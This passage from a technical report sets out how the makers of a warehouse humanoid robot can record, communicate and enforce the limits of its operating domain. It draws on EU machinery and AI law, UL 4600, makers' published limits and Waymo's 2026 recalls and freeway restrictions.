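| Wet floor | Known to be unsafe | Falls on about half of wet crossings | About once a day, through mopping and spills |
| 14 kg tote | Known to be unsafe | 8 falls in 59 runs with the monitor off, 59 refusals in 59 runs with it on | Packers overfill about two totes a day, few of them by this much |
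| Visitor without training | Legal, and not tested | The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that restrict public access; trials used dummies and trained staff | About once a week |
| Light below 200 lux | Not tested | Simulated images only | About once a month, when somebody switches off the wrong lamps |
| Person within 5 m while the robot walks at full speed | Known to be unsafe | Calculated stopping distance of 4.98 m | Many times an hour |

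The register also has to record what happens when each condition occurs:

| Excluded condition | How it comes to notice | What the robot does | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | Staff see the water | Walks on and may fall | Whoever sees it stops the robot and blocks the aisle |
| 14 kg tote | The robot weighs the tote | Refuses it and reports the weight | The packer takes something out |
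| Visitor without training | The door's badge reader, or staff | Treats the visitor like anyone else | The supervisor stops the robot and escorts the visitor out |
| Light below 200 lux | The robot's light sensor | Stops and messages the supervisor | The supervisor restores the lighting before a restart |
| Person within 5 m | Distance sensors, except behind racks | Slows to a standstill over 2 seconds | The robot; people wait until it is still |

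The most important cell in the register records that the robot keeps walking on a slippery floor and may fall. The robot enforces its maximum payload itself, but only the staff can keep it off floors below the minimum friction. The register shows this difference, whereas the two limits look equally firm in the domain's table.

Staff can see water but not a friction coefficient, so the entry excludes wet surfaces. Some of these may still have enough grip, so the rule excludes slightly more than the robot's limit requires, but this is reasonable because anyone can apply it.

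The frequency column shows a different problem with the last entry. If people come within 5 m of the robot many times an hour, they are part of its normal work. The maker should add them to the domain, along with a requirement that the robot slow down, as Felske and colleagues did with walkers in the harvester's field. Only a failure to slow down then remains outside the domain.

Before launch, these frequencies are partly guesses. The site can improve them with records it may already have, such as weights from the packing station, visits logged at the door and the cleaners' rota. It should also ask the packers, who know which shortcuts people take when a lorry is waiting.

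### The same facts for the operator

The register is for engineers, buyers and inspectors. A packer needs a version that takes a minute to read:

- If you see water on the floor, stop the robot and block the aisle. It cannot detect water and falls on about half of wet patches.
- Put no more than 12 kg in a tote, including the tote itself. The robot will refuse a heavier one. Take something out before you offer it again.
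- Do not let anyone in who hasn't had the training. The robot cannot tell. If you find an untrained visitor, stop the robot and walk them out.
- If the lights go dim, the robot should stop. We have not tested its work in poor light, so stop it yourself if it keeps walking. Restore the lights before you restart it.
- Stay more than 5 m from the robot until it stands still. That is just over four pallet lengths. It needs over two seconds to stop, and it cannot see you behind a rack.

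This version leaves out the run counts, the lux figure and the draft standard because a packer can't use them. It keeps every statement about what the robot cannot detect, because in those cases a person is the only protection. It also keeps "falls on about half" distinct from "have not tested", because a worker who has seen the robot cope once in poor light might otherwise think the warning is wrong.

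A shorter notice might read, "Use on dry, well-lit floors only. Do not overload. Keep a safe distance. Authorised staff only." This is accurate, but a new worker could easily assume that the robot checks the floor as well as the weight, and would not know what to do about a spill.

The maker can test a warning by, for example, showing it to ten new workers and asking what they would do about a puddle in aisle four. If several expect the robot to walk around the water, the warning needs rewriting.

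### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, takes effect on 20 January 2027. Until then, makers follow *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which already requires them to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and to warn users about misuse "which experience has shown might occur".

Under the new regulation, the maker's risk assessment starts with the limits of the machine, which "include the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse thereof". The maker must therefore include overfilled totes in its analysis even if the domain excludes them.

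The regulation also requires the maker to first remove the hazard or reduce it through the design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the risk that remains. For the overfilled tote, a design measure would be a smaller tote that ordinary goods cannot fill beyond 12 kg. A protective measure would be a scale that holds back heavy totes before they reach the robot. The maker may use a warning label only for the risk that remains after the first two steps.

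The regulation requires the instructions to describe the machine's intended use, the remaining risks, the ways people should not use it and the conditions in which it is stable. For a humanoid, those conditions should include at least floor friction, slope and payload, so the law requires part of the ODD to be in the instructions. The regulation's list of required contents has no item for conditions the maker has not tested, so a register with a category for them goes further.

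Two other provisions affect how the maker writes. The information needed to control the machine must not overload the operator, which is a good reason to keep the register separate from the notice on the wall. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. A promotional film in which the humanoid walks past visitors in a dimly lit aisle would be hard to reconcile with the five entries above.

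The maker can publish the instructions digitally. Users must be able to save and print them, and to download them throughout the machine's lifetime, according to *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (Heuer-James, Schmeling and colleagues, 2023).

One requirement comes close to giving the domain legal force. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This would cover a humanoid that strays into the canteen or lifts a ladder instead of a tote, but not one that carries a permitted tote along a permitted aisle in the dark. The regulation's main list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so a maker that freezes the robot's policy before sale might argue that the rule doesn't apply.

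### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires something closer to the register. Instructions for high-risk AI systems must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider tested for, and known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger people. A learned component that detects people for a robot could count as high-risk, because its failure could injure someone.

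However, Article 13 no longer applies directly to machinery. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products under that section, and Article 13 is not among them, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

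The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives the wording, under which the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's whole section on high-risk systems, including Article 13. The dates are now as follows:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
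| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone AI systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into products under other EU safety laws; deadline for the machinery requirements to apply |

The European Parliament set out the two postponed dates for high-risk systems when it adopted its position on the omnibus. A company that puts a humanoid on the market in February 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general rules on instructions and misuse, but it may have no AI-specific rules on instructions to follow for up to another 18 months.

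EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, makers can use standards developed under the AI Act to show that they comply. A maker that prepares its register now, with Article 13 in mind, is unlikely to waste the effort.

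### How UL 4600 treats an exclusion

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, addresses exclusions more directly than either European law. Developers use it to build a safety case, which the UN's driving regulations also require. In its scope, the third edition (UL, March 2023) allows a developer to leave a difficult condition out of the ODD, but only if the developer argues that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

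UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. The safety case still covers snow because it may fall without warning during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can still stop in its lane, but must also provide evidence that snow is rare enough at that location for the occasional stop in a lane to be an acceptable risk. In another example, the ODD excludes unpaved roads, and the developer must explain how it will quickly identify roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing.

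The same reasoning applies to road vehicles more generally. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* points out that a narrower ODD reduces what the safety case has to cover, but the developer then has to ensure that the vehicle stays inside the ODD.

UL 4600's scope refers to vehicles, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as also covering other products that work without human supervision. The snow argument is a good test for the register whether or not the standard formally covers a humanoid. The maker has to show that the robot can stop safely in the excluded condition and that the condition is rare enough for those stops to be tolerable.

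The wet floor fails both tests, because the robot does not detect that it should stop and it encounters water about once a day. The maker's current entry describes the hazard, but the maker has not controlled it.

Dim light is less of a problem, because the robot can measure it and it happens only about once a month. But the robot has to stop in dim light, where the maker has no real trials. "Not tested" is therefore acceptable for carrying totes but not for stopping. If the maker ran 59 stops in dim light without a failure, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 stop in 20 fails. At one stop a month, that means less than one failed stop every 20 months on average.

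### What two makers publish

Boston Dynamics publishes limits for Spot, a four-legged robot with an optional arm, and the Chinese company UBTECH publishes limits for its humanoid robot.

| | Spot with its arm | UBTECH's humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Professional handling, imaging and sensing in industrial or controlled places | Research and education |
| People | Trained operators; bystanders may be present occasionally | Adults only; inexperienced users need trained help |
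| Temperature | −20 to 45 °C | 0 to 30 °C, with humidity below 75 per cent |
| Distance | Allow at least 1.2 m in front and behind and 2 m at the sides for a stop | Stay out of the range of the arms and legs |
| Stopping | The motors lose power, and the robot and its arm collapse | A remote control stiffens the joints; a button on the back cuts the power |

Boston Dynamics says much more about what happens when something goes wrong. It gives a maximum response time of 200 milliseconds for the stop, and warns that the robot may tip over if it stops on a slope or stairs. It also says that Spot's obstacle avoidance protects only the body and legs, so the arm can still hit things. That last warning, like the packer's notice about water, corrects an assumption most operators would probably make.

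UBTECH's advice on distance is harder to follow in an emergency. UBTECH tells people to stay out of reach while the robot moves, but to press the button on its back if the remote control fails. Somebody would have to walk up to an out-of-control robot, and a humanoid is likely to fall when it loses power. The notice has no instructions for approaching it.

Neither maker's list of limits works as a register. Boston Dynamics' list prohibits using the arm in homes, as a weapon, to carry hazardous materials or as a climbing aid, without giving reasons. The reason for the weapon ban is easy to guess, but the list doesn't show whether homes are excluded because the robot did badly in tests there, because the company never ran such tests, or because its lawyers objected.

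Boston Dynamics also requires buyers to assess the risks of their particular use, including floors, slopes, stairs and lighting, before switching the arm on. This is partly unavoidable, because the company cannot know what each buyer will ask the arm to pick up. But buyers need the maker's test results to assess a slope properly, so the maker should provide those too.

Its guidance on misuse is weaker. Boston Dynamics describes foreseeable misuse as something that "appears as a form of misconduct" and suggests that it is less likely than intended use. But adding one more item to a tote to save a trip is hardly misconduct, and misuse can be less common than normal use without being rare. Two overfilled totes a day are only 0.4 per cent of the warehouse's runs, but more than 700 a year.

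UBTECH's "research and education" label makes its robots' purpose clear, but it wouldn't exempt every robot sold under it from European machinery law. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which doesn't describe a robot that spends a year in a classroom.

### Do exclusions shift the blame?

Critics can reasonably suspect that a list of excluded uses protects the maker more than the user. Because the maker writes the list, it can respond to each new failure by forbidding another use, then blame the customer for the next accident. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the original proposal for the Machinery Regulation, defined intended use as use in accordance with the instructions, which the maker also writes.

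Some makers' terms place responsibility for safe use on the customer or user. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), safe use depends on the customer's compliance with the documentation. Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, has users of its robot dogs promise to be responsible for their actions and "all consequences arising therefrom". Under a safety sheet for Unitree's humanoids on the website of the distributor Legit, the user must judge the robot's state and choose the right way to control it.

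An exclusion should count in the maker's favour only if somebody can detect the condition, the right person knows about it, and something enforces the limit. If nobody and nothing enforces the limit, the exclusion is only a disclaimer. In slides on safety cases, Koopman (2024) asks who or what enforces operational limits.

A rough calculation shows how much difference enforcement makes:

Falls per day = occurrences per day × share that nobody catches × chance of a fall when nobody does

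Suppose the staff deal with nine wet patches in ten before the robot arrives. With one patch a day and a fall on half the crossings, the robot falls 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times a day, or once every 20 days. Overfilled totes are twice as common, but suppose the robot's weight check misses only 1 in 100. If the robot falls with 1 in 20 of those it carries, as assumed earlier, it falls 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a day, or once every 1,000 days. Each exclusion gets one line on the packer's notice, but the weight limit protects against falls far better.

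The maker could make the wet-floor rule enforceable by having the mop cupboard unlock only when the robot is parked. Most wet floors would then occur while the robot was standing still. Spills could still happen while it was moving, so the maker would also need a sensor to detect water or a policy that can cross it.

Communication alone is not enough to protect the visitor, who is most at risk because they have never seen the notice. The warning has to reach the host, and the locked door has to work even if the host forgets.

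Some limits are easy to state but too hard for people to follow. Clearpath Robotics requires a trained operator to watch its wheeled robots constantly while they navigate by themselves, ready to press a wireless stop. Few people can do that for a whole shift. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a maker of the warehouse humanoid should not depend on such monitoring for safety.

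Users still bear some responsibility. If a site wedges the badge door open after the maker has explained why it must stay shut, the site deserves much of the blame for any harm that results. The register also helps assign responsibility, because it records who agreed to do what before anything went wrong.

The register is less effective against a maker that avoids finding out which conditions are unsafe. A failed test produces an entry marked "known to be unsafe", which a lawyer could quote after an accident, so a maker may prefer to skip the test and write "not tested". Buyers can discourage this by asking for the register before they sign. If an untested condition occurs every day and only a warning is in place to prevent an accident, the buyer has good reason to delay the purchase until the maker has tested it.

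## Widening or narrowing the domain after deployment

The warehouse manager who asked about steel gratings may eventually be able to use the humanoid on them. If it passes the maker's tests on gratings, the maker can add a row for them to the domain's table. The domain may also have to shrink, for example if robots keep falling in a condition that caused no trouble before launch. Both changes set new limits for robots already in use, so the maker needs rules for when to change a limit, what to retest and who decides.

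Widening the domain calls for much stronger evidence than narrowing it, because a mistaken extension may injure somebody, while a needless restriction only means some lost work. The maker should narrow the domain on the day of a serious incident, before anyone has established the cause, and widen it only after planned tests.

### Adding a condition

Suppose the warehouse wants to save electricity by dimming some aisles to 120 lux, and the maker considers lowering the light limit from 200 lux to 100. It needs evidence of four things:

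- The training data include enough images from 100 to 200 lux.
- The robot can carry totes at 100 lux, including the heaviest tote on the most slippery permitted floor.
- It can detect people and stop safely in that light.
- The monitor stops the robot below the new limit, for example at 90 lux.

The earlier run counts still apply, with 59 clean runs as a first screen and 299 where a failure means a fall. Ordinary work in the old domain doesn't count towards them. The robot stops when the lights go dim, about once a month, so a year of work gives about 12 stops and no experience of carrying totes in dim light. The maker has to arrange supervised trials, perhaps in a closed aisle at night with a tester ready to stop the robot.

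A new limit can also affect other rows of the table. If the cameras take 0.2 seconds longer to recognise a person at 100 lux, the stopping distance grows from 4.98 m to 5.50 m, and the 5-metre limit is no longer enough.

### Restricting after an incident

A single injury, a fall near a person or a failed stop should be enough to restrict the ODD. So should an ODD exit that the monitor missed, even if it caused no harm, because the monitor would probably miss similar exits at other sites. The restriction should cover every robot with the same software unless the maker can show that the cause is local.

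The maker should decide in advance how many minor failures will trigger an investigation. On the earlier figures, the humanoid drops about 1.4 totes per 10,000 trips, which take 20 days. If that rate is right, there would be five or more drops in only 1.4 per cent of 20-day periods. A maker that checked the count every 20 days and investigated at five or more would have a false alarm about once every four years. If a night shift raised the rate to 10.5 per 10,000 trips, as in the earlier example, the count would typically reach five in about ten days.

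Removing aisle four from the robot's map is a more reliable restriction than sending staff an email about it.

### Repeating tests after an update

The tests to repeat depend on what the maker changed:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The learned policy | All limit tests, stop tests and a set of ordinary runs |
| The monitor's threshold | Tests on both sides of the affected limit, with a count of needless stops |
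| A camera or its mounting | Tests of light, objects and detecting people |
| The map or a site rule | A check that the robot obeys the new rule |

The 649 runs for friction and payload take about 32 hours, so a maker could repeat them every month. Doing 299 runs at each setting instead of 59 would take a week of testing day and night. The maker might do the longer test only for retrained policies and use the shorter one for small changes elsewhere.

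Every past incident should become a permanent test, with variations. If the robot walked through yellow tape across an aisle, the maker should also test it with red tape, a chain and a row of cones, because retraining may have fixed the robot's behavior only in that exact scene.

### Who decides

Waymo changed the limits on its robotaxis several times in 2026, and its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, describe who made the decisions. A Field Safety Committee imposes restrictions, and a separate Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually fixes with a software update, so the cars don't have to return to a factory.

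This division would suit the humanoid's maker. A site supervisor should be able to stop a robot or close an aisle without asking anyone, and the maker's safety lead should be able to restrict the whole fleet. Widening the domain should also require agreement from someone who isn't responsible for sales and from the site, which may have to change its lamps or training. In California, the regulator that issues a robotaxi's permit must also approve major changes to its domain. A warehouse robot doesn't have a permit like this, so the buyer should insist on a contractual right to refuse a wider domain.

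### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, though nobody was hurt, and Waymo suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

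Waymo narrowed the domain the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

NHTSA treated the narrower domain as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file a description of the final remedy. That was reasonable, because the restriction made the car less likely to encounter a flood but did not correct its response to one. The car could still have mishandled a road flooded by a burst water main on a sunny day.

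### Construction zones in the spring

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

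On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June, and a week later it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

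Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned works and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but riders returned only in late July. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported their return on 29 July. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) describes a gradual return that started in Phoenix. The gap of about five weeks suggests that Waymo widened the domain in stages.

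Time on the freeway is a poor measure of whether the fix worked, because a car might drive for days without meeting a closure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 closure in 100, Waymo would need them to handle 299 closures correctly without entering any, across a realistic variety of layouts. The recall report describes the 13 spring incidents but doesn't count the closures that cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

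### The return of the problem in November

The incidents started again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November.

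The last three appear to be the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to 5 November, before the update. The later date is more likely, because it matches the recall notice and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on 17 November placed the event in the previous week. If the later date is correct, the update failed within three days.

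Another Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, usually so that people can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that most human drivers work out what to do even if they have never seen one. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

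The California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had kept entering construction zones after earlier restrictions and fixes. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. Hogan dates this nationwide pause to 18 November, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported it on the 17th. Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

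On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which it announced the next day. Both appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy on 30 November. The second concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

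The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable. The agency should specify how reliably the cars must do this, and over how many encounters, because Waymo could otherwise offer another software update as sufficient evidence.

Waymo's school bus recall suggests that installing a software update is not enough to prove a problem is fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near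 a school in Santa Monica.

### Would a different domain have helped?

The permitted domain included freeways, and a freeway with cones on it still counts as a freeway, so a check of road type, speed and weather would have found nothing wrong. American crash reports have a similar limitation. They record whether the car was within its ODD. The entry is "yes" in a February 2026 report on a Waymo freeway crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), but that doesn't show whether a temporary road condition contributed to the crash.

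Waymo could have tried to prevent the incidents in three ways. It could exclude the condition, improve the cars' ability to detect it, or improve what they do once they have detected it:

| Incident | Better exclusion | Better detection | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned works in Phoenix | Yes, with accurate closure times | Yes | Less relevant, as the cars missed the signs |
| Cones in the Bay Area | Only if Waymo knew of the closure | Yes, where the car missed the zone | Yes, where it put other hazards first |
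| Floodwater | Yes, if the forecast was right | No, the car detected the water | Yes, by stopping |
| Traffic break | No, it starts without notice | Possibly | Yes, by staying behind the police |
| Officer hidden from view | No | Limited, because something blocked the view | Yes, by waiting |

Adding "closed lanes" to a list of exclusions would not have helped by itself, because the cars were never supposed to drive in them. Excluding all freeways is easy to enforce through the map, but it also rules out the many freeway trips on which no lane is closed. A narrower option is to remove a stretch of freeway from the map while roadworks are planned there, with a margin in case the crew starts early. This would probably have prevented the Phoenix incidents, but a car could still meet a traffic break.

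Developers should work at least as hard on how a car responds to unplanned conditions as on how it detects them. The car in the flood had detected the danger, and the one at the intersection had already followed the officer's directions. A car that is unsure whether a lane is open should slow down early and ask for remote help, because it cannot always stop in a fast lane. If Waymo cannot find a safe fallback for such situations, freeways should stay outside the domain, by the same rule Brettin and colleagues propose for remote driving.

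### Waymo's safety record

Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything. The same is true of all 24 closed-lane incidents, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents".

Twenty-four incidents are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. The chance of a collision could still be as high as 12 per cent per incident, by the method behind the rule of three. This estimate assumes the incidents were independent, but seven of the cars entered closed lanes on the same day.

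Waymo's overall crash record is better evidence in its favour. Potter reports that the company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and, over its rider-only miles (those without a human driver), 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Comparisons of this kind use the number of crashes per distance driven. Waymo says the human benchmarks are statistically comparable, which by Thomas's standard means they cover the same mix of roads, weather and traffic.

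If the figures are right, the restriction also creates a risk, because some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will drive or hire a human driver instead, and may be more likely to crash.

An average over all miles can hide a serious problem in a rare condition. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of Waymo's miles were near freeway closures, and that its injury rate there was ten times the human rate. If its rate everywhere else was 82 per cent below the human rate, its overall rate would still be 81 per cent below, assuming the human rate is the same in both places. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone doesn't affect the crash record. Closures also change who is most at risk, because road workers rely on the cones to keep traffic away from them.

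California was right to restrict Waymo's freeway driving, even if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average, because the cars entered closed lanes after each of the changes the company made in April, June and early November. Rides on city streets could continue during the restriction.

### What carries over to robots

Robot makers have far fewer machines to learn from than Waymo does. If all 4,488 Waymo cars had run on all 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, the 11 incidents would amount to about one per 16,000 vehicle-days. At the same rate, a maker with 20 humanoids could expect to wait more than two years for its first incident. It would need staged tests to find the problem sooner, and it should take a single incident more seriously than Waymo might.

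Waymo owns its vehicles, so it could apply the flood restriction to all of them on the same day. A company that sells robots needs to know which software version each customer has, and needs a way to send out new limits. Some customers will keep their robots off the internet for security. The maker could set each robot to stop working after, say, 30 days unless the customer installs the current limits, but it would still need to phone customers the same day about a dangerous fault.

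Outsiders can follow Waymo's decisions almost day by day because American law requires recall reports for vehicles. A warehouse robot isn't a road vehicle, so its maker doesn't file them. An employer may have to report a serious injury to a workplace safety agency, but an incident as harmless as Waymo's 24 might never leave the site's own log. Buyers can partly make up for this by requiring the maker to share incidents from other sites, without customers' names. Each entry should include:

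- the versions of the software and the domain;
- the measured conditions, such as light and payload;
- whether the robot detected the problem, and what it did next;
- how often robots met the same condition without trouble.

The last item supplies the failure rate that readers could not get from Waymo's recall report.

A warehouse floor can change every day, as staff move pallets, replace lamps and tape off aisles. Like a closed freeway lane, a taped-off aisle is closed even though its floor, slope and light may all still be within the humanoid's limits. The maker should test the robot with taped-off aisles, and with a worker who holds up a hand to stop it.

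The warehouse has an advantage over Waymo because it controls its own closures. Staff can close an aisle on the robot's map before they put up the tape, so the robot doesn't have to recognise the tape. The supervisor can walk the floor before each shift and compare it with the map. An aisle that is taped off but still open on the map should go into the incident log, even if no robot has tried to enter it.
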